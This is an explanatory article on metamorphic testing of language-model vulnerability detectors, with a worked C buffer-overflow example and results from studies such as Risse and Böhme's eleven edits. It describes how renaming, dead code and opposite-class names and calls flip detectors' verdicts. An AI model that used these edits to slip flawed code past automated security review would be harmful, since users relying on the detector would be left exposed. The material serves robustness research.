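# Code edits that keep a program's behaviour but change a language model's vulnerability verdict

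## Vulnerability verdicts, behaviour-preserving edits and how flips are counted

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its authors did not intend, such as leak data, crash or run the attacker's own code. Researchers have used language models to look for vulnerabilities since about 2020. The model receives a piece of source code and returns a verdict of vulnerable or safe. To test how much the verdict depends on the flaw and how much on the wording of the code, researchers rewrite the code without changing what it does and ask the model again. For example, renaming a variable does not change what a C program does. If the verdict changes after the edit, the researchers count a flip.

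Much of the vocabulary comes from two public catalogues. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) numbers each publicly known vulnerability in a particular product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, sorts flaws by type. MITRE's *CWE-120* describes the "classic buffer overflow", in which a program copies input into a block of memory without checking that it fits. CWE classes form a hierarchy. GCVE's *CWE 120*, a copy of the same record in another vulnerability database, lists the class as a child of CWE-787, which covers any write outside the bounds of a buffer. One flaw can therefore correctly have both a narrow CWE number and a broad one.

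A model's verdict can take several forms. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies, some of which used more than one form. The model answered yes or no in 156 studies, picked a CWE class in 90, and was asked about one given class at a time in only 27, for instance whether a function contains CWE-120. A model may also give a cause for the flaw it reports, such as a line that copies the input when nothing checks its length. A correct verdict does not guarantee a sound explanation. If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, a model that answers at random gets about half its verdicts right without a sound reason for any of them.

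Researchers get verdicts from two kinds of system, fine-tuned detectors and prompted models. To build a fine-tuned detector, they take a model already trained on a large body of code, replace its last layer with one that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and train it further on thousands of functions labelled vulnerable or safe. A number above some threshold, usually one half, means vulnerable. Most older detectors output only that number. A prompted model is a general language model that researchers use without changing its weights. They give it a question, such as "Is the following code vulnerable? Yes or No", followed by the code. The prompt may include a few solved examples or a request to reason step by step, and the answer can include an explanation. The answer can also vary when the same prompt is run twice, which makes flips harder to count.

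Both sorts of system read code as text. A C compiler discards comments and layout, and local variable names do not affect the instructions it produces. A language model receives all of these as tokens (short chunks of characters), along with the code that determines whether the flaw exists, and nothing in its design forces it to ignore the comments, layout or names.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, put the requirement into symbols. Let c be a code sample and g(c) its true label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. An edit t is a function that takes one code sample and returns another. The edit preserves the label if

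g(t(c)) = g(c) for every sample c in the data set.

A behaviour-preserving edit, which most papers call a semantics-preserving transformation, leaves the program doing the same thing on every input, so its vulnerability status also stays the same. This condition is slightly stricter than keeping the vulnerability label unchanged. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in an error message changes what the program does but not its label.

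If f(c) is the model's verdict, a flip is a case where f(t(c)) ≠ f(c). Risse and Böhme also define the opposite kind of edit, one that inverts the label so that g(t(c)) ≠ g(c), such as a patch that repairs a vulnerable function. A good detector keeps its verdict when the edit preserves behaviour and changes it when the edit is a patch, so both tests are needed. For example, a detector that calls every function vulnerable never flips, but it is right exactly half the time on vulnerable-patched pairs, which match a flawed function with its repaired version.

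### One C function and four edits

This short function prints a name badge with a row and a column number:

```c
void print_badge(const char *name, int id) {
    char buf[16];
    int row = id / 10;
    int col = id % 10;
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("%s %d %d\n", buf, row, col);
}
```

The flaw is in the fifth line. The function `strcpy` copies characters from `name` into `buf` until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the string, without checking the size of `buf`. The array holds 16 bytes, including the zero byte, so a name of 16 or more characters overwrites adjacent memory. With a suitable name, an attacker may be able to overwrite the function's return address and take control of the program. Adding `if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;` before the copy would fix this.

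Renaming gives the variables neutral names:

```c
void print_badge(const char *var0, int var1) {
    char var2[16];
    int var3 = var1 / 10;
    int var4 = var1 % 10;
    strcpy(var2, var0);
    printf("%s %d %d\n", var2, var3, var4);
}
```

The compiler uses a name only to work out which variable a line refers to. The edit renamed every occurrence consistently and no two variables share a name, so each line refers to the same memory as before. `var2` still holds 16 bytes, and the copy into it is still unchecked.

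Dead code is code that sits where it can never run:

```c
void print_badge(const char *name, int id) {
    char buf[16];
    int row = id / 10;
    int col = id % 10;
    if (0) {
        if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
    }
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("%s %d %d\n", buf, row, col);
}
```

In C the condition 0 counts as false, so the line inside the block never runs. That line is identical to the repair, but a long name still reaches `strcpy`.

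Reordering swaps two statements that do not depend on each other, here the lines that compute `row` and `col`:

```c
void print_badge(const char *name, int id) {
    char buf[16];
    int col = id % 10;
    int row = id / 10;
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("%s %d %d\n", buf, row, col);
}
```

Neither line reads a value that the other writes, and both run on every call, so `row` and `col` end up with the same values. The copy still follows them with no check in between. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, formally require the two statements to be in the same stretch of code without branches and to have no data or control dependence on each other. Order does matter elsewhere in `print_badge`, where moving the `printf` line before `strcpy` would make the program print uninitialised memory. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples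 for Models of Code*, left reordering out of their experiments partly because a safe swap needs deeper program analysis, while they could rename a variable or add an unused one without analysing the program at all.

Reformatting changes only line breaks and spaces:

```c
void print_badge(const char *name,int id){char buf[16];
int row=id/10;int col=id%10;strcpy(buf,name);
printf("%s %d %d\n",buf,row,col);}
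```

Outside string constants and a few special lines, C treats any run of spaces and line breaks as a single separator. The compiler sees the same sequence of symbols and produces the same program, overflow included. (In Python, where indentation marks which lines belong to a loop or a condition, the same edit needs more care.)

Whether an attacker can reach the overflow depends on the code that calls `print_badge`, which none of the four edits changes. So either all five versions are vulnerable or none are, and a detector should give them all the same verdict.

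Studies with hundreds of samples use scripts to make behaviour-preserving edits, but a script can make a mistake that changes what the program does. To guard against this in *Beyond True or False*, a 2026 study of the reasoning in vulnerability reports, for example, two authors marked the lines that cause each flaw and kept the edits away from them. They also used self-contained test programs so that a compiler could check every result.

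### Families of edits

The four edits above belong to larger families. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) found 121 different edits across 45 studies from 2019 to September 2024. The table lists the main families of edits and the share of studies that used each.

| Family | Example | Share of the 45 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming identifiers | `int a` becomes `int var1` | 86.5% |
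| Inserting dead code | a new block under `if (false)` | 64.5% |
| Rewriting control flow | a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop | 58% |
| Rewriting data | `8` becomes `2 * 4` | about half |
| Small local rewrites | `a += b` becomes `a = a + b` | 36% |
| Restructuring functions | a block of code moves into a new function | 24.5% |
| Editing comments | old comments go, or new ones appear | under 10% |
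| Replacing library calls | `printf` becomes `cout` | 6% |

Layout changes fall into a miscellaneous category and appear in only a few studies. The share for reordering is hard to determine because Asgari and colleagues put swaps of independent statements in four categories.

Renaming and dead code come first in the table for practical reasons. A short script can apply them in almost any language with little risk of breaking the program. The experimenter can also choose the text they add, for example by taking a variable name or dead block from a function with the opposite label, so that a vulnerable function acquires words typical of safe ones. The `if (0)` block in `print_badge` is an edit of this type, since its one line could have come from the repaired version. Swapping two lines adds no new text, so flip rates for different families of edits measure rather different things. A small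 flip rate for reordering is little evidence of how the same model would respond to a well-chosen name.

The families also differ in how much of the code they change. Renaming a variable changes every line that mentions it, but the tree of statements and expressions that a compiler builds from the code keeps its shape. Replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop changes the structure of that tree.

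### Where the method comes from

Engineers normally test a program by comparing its output with the right answer, but often nobody knows the right answer. Testers call this the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed getting around it by deriving new test cases from old ones and checking a relation that must hold between the outputs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network it is hard to verify that a path is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. If the program returns two different lengths, the tester knows it contains an error without knowing the true distance.

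The same reasoning applies to a model that reads code, with the model as the program under test and the code sample as its input. If the model calls `print_badge` vulnerable and its renamed copy safe, we know without a label that one of the two verdicts is wrong. This is useful because vulnerability data sets drawn from real software projects often contain wrong labels, as Kaniewski and colleagues point out.

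The first experiments of this kind on models of code, in 2019, did not involve vulnerabilities. Several used code2vec, a neural network that reads the body of a Java method and predicts its name. Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019), in *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, gave it a method that checks whether a number is prime. It correctly predicted "isPrime" when the method used a `for` loop. When they replaced that with an equivalent `while` loop, it predicted "skip", and "isPrime" was not among its top five guesses.

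Yefet and colleagues searched for the edits that would mislead the model most. Training a neural network involves computing how to change its weights to make the right answer more likely. They instead kept the weights fixed and computed which variable name would make a chosen wrong answer more likely, tried that name, and repeated the step if necessary. For a method that sorts an array, code2vec predicted the name "sort" with 98.5% probability. After they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted "contains" with 99.97%. When they kept the original names and added an unused variable, `int upperhexdigits`, it predicted "escape" with 100%.

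Across three types of network, the search produced a wrong answer chosen in advance in up to 89% of cases, and some wrong answer in up to 94%. The search requires access to the internals of the model or of a similar one. In one example closely related to security, a model had to fill a gap in a C# program with the right variable. Renaming a variable in a different method made the model pick the wrong one, and the resulting program still compiled.

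In the 2020 study, Rabin and colleagues measured how often edits change predictions instead of relying on single examples. They applied six edits to the test programs of nine models (three kinds of network, each trained on three Java data sets) and computed the percentage of edited programs whose prediction changed. Even renaming a variable or swapping two independent statements changed predictions. Networks given information about how data flows through a program changed their predictions less often than those given only its syntax, and larger training sets helped in most cases.

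Researchers in this area only gradually began to study vulnerability verdicts. Of the 45 studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed, six tested vulnerability detection, and only five included a GPT-type model. Most of the models were small ones, such as CodeBERT, that researchers had to fine-tune for each task.

### Counting flips

Suppose a model judges 100 functions and gets 60 right. A researcher applies one edit to every function and asks again. Ten of the right verdicts are now wrong, and eight of the wrong ones are now right.

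| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong on the original | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Let N be the number of functions, B the number right on the original code, L the number that go from right to wrong (losses) and G the number that go from wrong to right (gains). Three measures follow:

- flip rate = (L + G) / N = (10 + 8) / 100 = 18%
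- correct-to-wrong rate = L / B = 10 / 60, or about 17%
- net accuracy change = (G − L) / N = (8 − 10) / 100 = −2 percentage points

Accuracy has fallen only from 60% to 58%, but 18 of the 100 verdicts have changed. The same accuracies could result from as few as two flips, both from right to wrong, or as many as 82, with 42 right verdicts turning wrong and all 40 wrong ones turning right. If a paper reports only these accuracies, the flip rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 82%. If it also reports the flip rate, readers can calculate the number of right verdicts that turned wrong as N × (flip rate − net change in accuracy) / 2. Here that is 100 × (0.18 + 0.02) / 2 = 10, so the other 8 flips were from wrong to right.

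The net change is also the least certain of the three. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin could easily split ten to eight, so the two-point drop is weak evidence that the edit harms accuracy.

When the verdict is yes or no, every flip turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, because the edit doesn't change the true label. A model that has to name a CWE class can also switch from one wrong class to another, a flip counted in neither L nor G. Rabin and colleagues therefore sorted their results into five groups, separating wrong answers that stay the same from those that change to a different wrong answer.

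Many papers report precision, recall and F1 instead of the accuracy used in this example. Precision is the share of functions the model calls vulnerable that really are. Recall is the share of truly vulnerable functions that the model finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. F1 suits data in which vulnerable functions are rare, because a model could reach high accuracy on such data by calling everything safe.

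Suppose that 50 of the 100 functions are vulnerable and that the model at first calls 60 functions vulnerable, 35 of them correctly. Its precision is 58% (35/60), its recall is 70% (35/50), and its F1 score is 64%. Suppose also that six of the ten losses and five of the eight gains concern vulnerable functions. After the edit, the model correctly identifies 34 vulnerable functions and still calls 60 functions vulnerable. Precision is now 57%, recall 68% and F1 62%. Like accuracy, F1 changes little despite the 18 flips because the losses and gains mostly cancel.

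Neither F1 nor the flip rate shows which way the verdicts moved. In this example, nine verdicts went from vulnerable to safe and nine from safe to vulnerable. A vulnerable function that the model newly labels safe is the more dangerous case for someone who relies on the tool, because people might not check it again.

Real results can be more lopsided than this. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) used the same three measures on a related task, in which models read a hardware design and write formal statements about how the circuit must behave. Giving variables neutral names raised the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, from 53.9% to 63.7% over 295 test items, but the model now failed 19.5% of the items it had got right before. That is about 31 losses and 60 gains, a flip rate of about 31%. Accuracy alone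 would suggest that renaming helps, without showing the losses.

The 295 items came from 40 programs, and errors within one program tend to occur together. Aditi therefore estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole programs, which gives a more realistic margin of error than treating the items as independent.

Papers use different names for these measures. Asgari and colleagues counted more than 60 metric names in the 45 studies they examined. The flip rate is also called "prediction change percentage", and studies of deliberate attacks usually report a measure close to the correct-to-wrong rate as the "attack success rate".

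An attack success rate often comes from a search, which makes it hard to compare with the other figures. In the example above, each function got one edit and one new verdict, but an attacker can try many names on the same function and needs only one to work. If each name had an independent 5% chance of flipping a given verdict, then with the same model, one try per function would flip 5% of the verdicts and ten tries would flip about 40% at least once.

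## Eleven edits applied to six fine-tuned detectors

Risse and Böhme presented their experiment at USENIX Security 2024, and other researchers have since reused its edits. They applied the same edit once to every function, without searching for the most damaging one. They also trained detectors on edited code to see whether that fixes the problem, and tested whether detectors can tell a flawed function from its repaired version.

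### The detectors, the data and the edits

The six detectors are UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The first five were the best open-source entries on the vulnerability leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmark tasks for models of code. GraphCodeBERT is a relative of CodeBERT that also receives a graph of how data flows through a function. The models' developers had already trained them on between 2.3 million (VulBERTa) and 680 million (PLBart) code samples. Risse and Böhme then fine-tuned each one for ten epochs, or passes through the training data.

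These models date from 2020 to 2022, so the figures below describe older fine-tuned detectors. CoTexT, the largest, has 222 million parameters. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned models with about seven to eight billion, and they point out that the earlier study left out decoder-only models, the type behind today's chat systems. Current work has also moved on to agents that examine whole repositories, and code edits affect these too. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), the success rate of the best combination tested, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, fell from 63.3% to 36.8% after natural-looking edits.

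Risse and Böhme used two data sets. CodeXGLUE/Devign holds about 26,400 C functions, about 2,700 of them in the test set, from FFmpeg, a video toolkit, and QEMU, which emulates computer hardware. Its labels mark 45.6% of the functions as vulnerable, so accuracy is a reasonable score. VulDeePecker consists of C and C++ samples from a public vulnerability database and a collection of test programs with known bugs. Only 28.7% are vulnerable, mostly through buffer and resource-management errors, so they scored it by F1. Some of these samples leaked their labels, for example through a comment with the word "bad" above a flawed function. Risse and Böhme replaced the telltale words they found with random ones and removed duplicates.

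On unedited code, the detectors had accuracies of 0.633 to 0.693 on CodeXGLUE and F1 scores of 0.865 to 0.880 on VulDeePecker. The CodeXGLUE accuracies could not fall far before matching that of a detector that calls every function safe, which would get about 0.54.

The table lists the eleven edits. The last column shows how much accuracy the detectors lost on CodeXGLUE when only the test functions were edited. Where Risse and Böhme give a range, it runs from the least to the most affected detector.

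| | Edit | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give all function parameters random names | about 1 or less |
| 2 | Change the order of the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| 3 | Rename the function | about 1 or less |
| 4 | Insert code that never runs | more than for renaming |
| 5 | Insert a comment | much more for UniXcoder than for the others |
| 6 | Move the code into a separate function | large only for CodeBERT |
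| 7 | Insert white space | under 1 on average |
| 8 | Define an extra function and call it | 1.8 to 18.1 |
| 9 | Remove all comments | about 1 or less |
| 10 | Insert code from the training set as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| 11 | Apply one of edits 1 to 10, chosen at random for each function | a mix of the above |

Two of these edits preserve behaviour only under certain conditions. Swapping the parameters of `print_badge` gives `print_badge(int id, const char *name)`, and a program that uses it works as before only if every call swaps its arguments too. Neither data set includes the calling code, so a detector's input is only the function, with its parameters reordered and the same flaw inside. Edit 8 adds a call that does run, so the extra function must not affect anything else.

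Risse and Böhme also checked that the edited code still looked like code people write. They measured how unlikely each edited function was under a simple statistical model of which token tends to follow which. Only random parameter names made the code less likely than the original, and that edit lowered accuracy by about a point or less, so unnatural-looking code doesn't explain the large losses. Random names are a milder test than names chosen to mislead.

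The edits that lowered the detectors' scores the most help show what the detectors had learned. Reordering parameters leaves the same words in the function, so it would not change the verdict of a detector that only counted words. These detectors lost up to 10.6 points, so the position of tokens near the top of the function also mattered to them. Edit 10 puts foreign code inside a comment, which a compiler discards, but the added code evidently influenced at least some of the detectors.

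### Algorithm 1: training on edited code

A natural response to such losses is to train the detector on edited code as well, so that it learns to disregard the edit. Earlier studies had done this and reported success, but they used similar edits on both sides, for example one method of renaming variables in training and another in testing. Risse and Böhme designed Algorithm 1 to find out whether the benefit extends to edits of a different kind. It has four steps:

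1. Train the detector on the original training set and score it on the original test set. This is the baseline.
2. Apply one edit to every function in the test set and score the same detector again.
3. Apply that edit to the training set too, train a new copy of the detector on the result, and score it on the edited test set.
4. Score the copy from step 3 on test sets that carry each of the other edits.

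The effect in each case is the new score minus the baseline. Steps 2 to 4 are repeated for every edit, and the effects from each step are averaged. With eleven edits, step 4 produces 11 × 10 = 110 scores for each detector on each data set. A detector that had learned to ignore irrelevant text would recover in both step 3 and step 4. If it recovers only in step 3, it has learned to handle one particular edit, which Risse and Böhme call overfitting to that edit.

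These are the average effects on CodeXGLUE accuracy:

| Detector | Baseline | Only test set edited | Same edit in training | Different edit in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.693 | −0.043 | −0.011 | −0.050 |
| CoTexT | 0.673 | −0.022 | −0.014 | −0.030 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.655 | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.021 |
| CodeBERT | 0.651 | −0.034 | −0.000 | −0.040 |
| VulBERTa | 0.639 | −0.017 | −0.004 | −0.025 |
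| PLBart | 0.633 | −0.021 | −0.007 | −0.026 |
| Average | 0.657 | −0.025 | −0.007 | −0.032 |

On VulDeePecker, editing only the test set lowered F1 by 0.043 on average. Training on the same edit recovered 69.0% of the drop in F1 on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different edit made the drop larger on average, by 30.2% on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

The last two percentages make the changes in score look larger than they are. They average each detector's own percentage change, so a detector that lost very little at first can dominate. On VulDeePecker, after training on a different edit, CoTexT's loss in score more than tripled, from 0.006 to 0.020, while GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, which had lost the most (0.093 and 0.082), lost slightly less. The average loss across the six detectors grew from 0.043 to 0.059, a little over a third.

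On CodeXGLUE the extra loss is 0.007, about 19 functions out of 2,700. The sampling error of a single accuracy score on a test set of that size is about 0.009. The extra loss is small but may well be real, because all six detectors moved in the same direction and each figure averages many pairs of edits. The experiment gives much stronger support to the claim that training on one edit does not protect against another.

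### What a loss of accuracy leaves out

Risse and Böhme treat a drop in accuracy as the share of verdicts that went from right to wrong. For instance, when whitespace edits lower accuracy by less than one point, they infer that fewer than 1% of predictions went from correct to incorrect. This holds only if no verdict went from wrong to right. If some did, the true share is larger, so the drop in accuracy is only a lower bound on that share and on the flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed in either direction. UniXcoder's average accuracy fell from 0.693 to 0.650, which is compatible with any flip rate from 4.3% to 65.7%.

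An edit can change far more verdicts than the drop in accuracy suggests. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a newer detector that cuts code down to the lines relevant to a suspected flaw and passes them to a fine-tuned model. The paper tests it on four of the eleven edits. On a balanced test set from PrimeVul, a collection of functions from real projects, moving the code into a separate function lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 67.5%. Before the edit, the detector found 45% of the flawed samples and raised no false alarms. Afterwards, it found 67.5% and wrongly flagged 32.5% of the safe ones. At least 22.5% of the flawed samples and 32.5% of the safe ones must therefore have changed verdict, a flip rate of at least 27.5% overall, although accuracy fell by only five points. The F1 score rose from 0.62 to 0.675.

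Counting changed predictions avoids this problem. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) did so for five detectors and found that only about 2% of the edits meant to preserve a vulnerability's own features changed a prediction. When the edits involved features that merely tend to accompany vulnerabilities, recall, which is still a net figure, fell by up to 29% for detectors that represent code as a graph.

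The other scores that Risse and Böhme report cannot be used to work out flip rates for their six detectors. For CodeBERT on CodeXGLUE, they list a recall of 0.572 and a false positive rate of 0.026. Since 45.6% of the functions are vulnerable, those numbers imply an accuracy of about 0.79, but the reported accuracy is 0.651. They probably kept the best value of each measure over the ten epochs, as they say they did for accuracy in one of their charts. If so, the scores before and after an edit may also come from different epochs, and so from slightly different versions of the same detector. To get flip rates, they would have had to store each version's verdicts and compare them function by function.

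### Algorithm 2: telling a flaw from its repair

Algorithm 2 uses an edit that should change the verdict. Devign's vulnerable functions come from just before a security fix, and an identifier was published for each fix. Risse and Böhme used these identifiers to fetch the repaired versions and build VulnPatchPairs, a data set of 13,100 vulnerable-patched pairs. They trained each detector on either Devign or VulnPatchPairs and tested it on both. The figures are average accuracies for the six detectors.

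| Trained on | Tested on CodeXGLUE | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | 0.657 | 0.434 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.559 | 0.598 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 on the pairs. The detectors trained in the usual way averaged 0.434, and the best of them, VulBERTa, reached 0.527. Training on pairs raised the average to 0.598, but the detectors then scored 0.559 on ordinary test data. Risse and Böhme describe this as notably better than guessing, although calling every function safe would score nearly as high on that data.

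A detector that scores below one half calls repaired functions vulnerable more often than flawed ones. If it calls a share r of the flawed functions vulnerable and a share p of the repaired ones, its accuracy is (r + 1 − p) / 2, because each kind makes up half of the test set. A detector that ignores the repair has r = p and scores exactly 0.5. The average score of 0.434 corresponds to a gap of about 13 percentage points between p and r, and CodeBERT's score of 0.294 to a gap of about 41. So the detectors reacted to some difference between the two versions, but in the wrong direction. One possible cause is the way the data set was put together. The flawed functions came from Devign and the repaired ones directly from the repositories, so the two halves could differ in formatting as well as in the repair. Risse and Böhme did not test this.

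CoTexT failed differently, by calling practically everything vulnerable. Its recall on the pairs was 1.000, but its accuracy was 0.503. Its F1 score of 0.667 was still the highest of the six, so a high F1 on paired data doesn't show that a detector can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

A detector that never changes its verdict passes Algorithm 1 and fails Algorithm 2, and the reverse can also happen. For example, a detector might call `print_badge` safe whenever the text contains `strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)`. Only the repaired version has that check, so the detector judges both versions correctly and passes Algorithm 2. But it also calls the flawed version safe when the check is added as dead code inside `if (0)`, so it fails Algorithm 1.

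Researchers have only partly adopted the pair test. *SBVUL* (2026) evaluated its detector on a sample from the 435 pairs in PrimeVul's paired test set, partly because other groups had published results on that set. *PatchCon* (2026) reports that most detectors still receive only standard scores such as accuracy and F1. Its own pairwise measures check whether a model rates the flawed function as more likely to be vulnerable than the repaired one. This is easier to satisfy than two correct verdicts, because a model can rank the pair correctly and still call both versions vulnerable.

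### How good are the labels?

These scores depend on the labels. Risse and Böhme manually checked 100 random CodeXGLUE functions labelled vulnerable. They confirmed a vulnerability in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide on the other 9 within ten minutes. They argue that better labels might change the absolute scores but should leave comparisons, such as edited against unedited code, about the same.

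This is a fair answer for Algorithm 1, except that wrong labels tend to make the measured loss smaller than the true loss. If a function is mislabelled, a verdict that actually changes from right to wrong counts as a gain. A flip rate avoids this problem because it needs no labels.

When a pair's supposedly flawed function contains no flaw, even a perfect detector gives both versions the same verdict and gets one of the two labels "wrong". With 23 such pairs in every 100, a perfect detector would score between about 0.84 and 0.89, depending on the undecided cases, so bad labels cannot account for an average of 0.434.

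In a later check, reported in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) had two security researchers independently review 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three data sets. The reviewers confirmed only 47 of the 100 from Devign. More than half of the wrong labels in that sample arose because Devign's makers found security fixes by searching for keywords in developers' messages. On these figures, a perfect detector would score only about 0.74 on the pairs, still well above what the six detectors achieved.

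In the same review, the reviewers confirmed 151 vulnerable functions across the three data sets. To tell that each one was vulnerable, they needed information from outside the function, such as what its callers pass in. `print_badge` is an example. If a single function usually does not contain the answer, a detector that scores well must have found other clues. To test how far such clues go, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. It reached 63.2% accuracy on Devign, compared with 63.3% for PLBart and 63.9% for VulBERTa in the earlier experiment.

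### Training on edited code as a remedy

Risse and Böhme also tried training on a wider range of edits. They applied one edit, chosen at random from nine, to each training function and tested the detector on the tenth. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, more than training on a single different edit but less than training on the tested edit itself. They had expected a partial recovery because the nine training edits often include one similar to the tenth, since several of the ten add or remove comments or otherwise insert text. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a new kind of edit.

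Another option is to clean the code before the detector reads it, by deleting comments and standardising names. Risse and Böhme accept that this would deal with some of their edits, but reply that the edits are only testing tools and a tester can replace them with others. Results for *LLMxCPG* support their reply. Its slices contain no comments, so removing comments had no effect on it. Renaming parameters still lowered its accuracy from 60.2% to 55.5% on one data set, though it raised accuracy by about a point on another.

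Later studies mostly use edited copies as extra training data. *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2024) reports gains of up to 10.1 points in accuracy and 23.6 in F1, although UniXcoder gained little. The test code was unedited, so the results show that the extra data helped with ordinary functions, but not how the detectors would handle edits absent from their training data.

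*LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) used a language model to produce extra data by refactoring flawed functions and writing new ones from examples. Classifiers trained on a mixture of both improved, but the paper describes the quality of the labels as questionable. Mislabelling is a particular risk when a model does the rewriting, since it may repair or remove the flaw in a function that is still labelled vulnerable.

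A more targeted approach starts from the features a detector wrongly relies on. *UntrustVul* (2025) identified lines that had nothing to do with the flaw, inserted them elsewhere as dead code, and retrained the detector with a method meant to stop it from using such lines as evidence. Detection improved by 3% on functions from the same projects and by 45% on data from other projects. That pattern makes sense if the detector had learned habits of particular projects that misled it on others. This is the most encouraging of these results, but it is little evidence of how the detector would handle new edits. Risse and Böhme had raised the same point about an earlier method of this type, which targeted variable and function names, because its developers had not tested it on edits it was not built for.

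Studies also differ on which models need the remedy. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) made 48,182 edited functions from 23,144 originals and found that UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average. The paper attributes this to contrastive learning, a form of training in which a model learns to give matching items similar internal representations. In Risse and Böhme's experiment, however, UniXcoder lost more than any other detector on CodeXGLUE. The choice of edits may explain the difference, since the 2025 study included changes such as reversing comparisons and converting loops, whereas UniXcoder's particular weakness in the earlier study was an inserted comment. Both studies also report only net changes.

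## Variable names as statistical cues to the verdict

Random parameter names lowered the accuracy of Risse and Böhme's detectors by about a point or less. But random strings rarely occur in training data, so a detector has had little chance to associate them with either verdict. A name that occurs mainly in vulnerable training functions could affect the verdict much more.

In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) tested their suspicion that detectors rely on spurious correlations, which are statistical links in the training data between the label and a feature unrelated to the flaw. For example, if one project's programmers often use the name `nbits` and the data set happens to include many vulnerable functions from that project, `nbits` becomes a sign of vulnerability.

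### Swapping in names from the other class

The edit has three steps:

1. Count how often each variable name occurs in the vulnerable and in the safe training functions.
2. For each class, keep the names that never occur in the other class and rank them by frequency.
3. In every test function, replace the variable names with names drawn at random from the top K of the opposite class. A vulnerable function gets names typical of safe code, and a safe function gets names typical of vulnerable code.

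Rahman and colleagues applied it to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, three of the six detectors in Risse and Böhme's study. They fine-tuned each on Devign and on Big-Vul, a set of 188,636 C and C++ functions of which 5.8% are labelled vulnerable. CodeBERT gave one test function with a memory leak a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. After they renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 0.23, although the leak was still there.

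The first row of the table gives F1 on unedited code. The others give the loss in F1 after renaming.

| | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, Big-Vul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, Big-Vul | GraphCodeBERT, Devign | GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, unedited | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Random names | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Top 100 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
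| Top 50 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Top 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Top 20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Top 15 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Top 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Top 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that more common names do more damage. That holds for CodeBERT on Devign, but elsewhere the trend is weak. On Big-Vul, most of the loss already appears with the top 100 names. The contrast with random names is much clearer. On both data sets, every detector lost more with names from the other class than with random names, except CodeBERT on Devign with the longest list.

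They ran a parallel test on function calls. They took calls common in one class and rare in the other and inserted them as dead code into functions from the class where they are rare. They added the calls in five blocks of five, each behind a condition that is never true.

| F1 after the edit | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, Big-Vul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, Big-Vul | GraphCodeBERT, Devign | GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul |
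|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dead code | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Calls from the other class | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Those calls and top-5 names | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

A detector that called every function vulnerable would score about 0.11 on Big-Vul, so the three detectors did no better than that after this edit. On Devign it would score about 0.63, as high as the real detectors scored on unedited code, but a large drop there still means that many verdicts changed.

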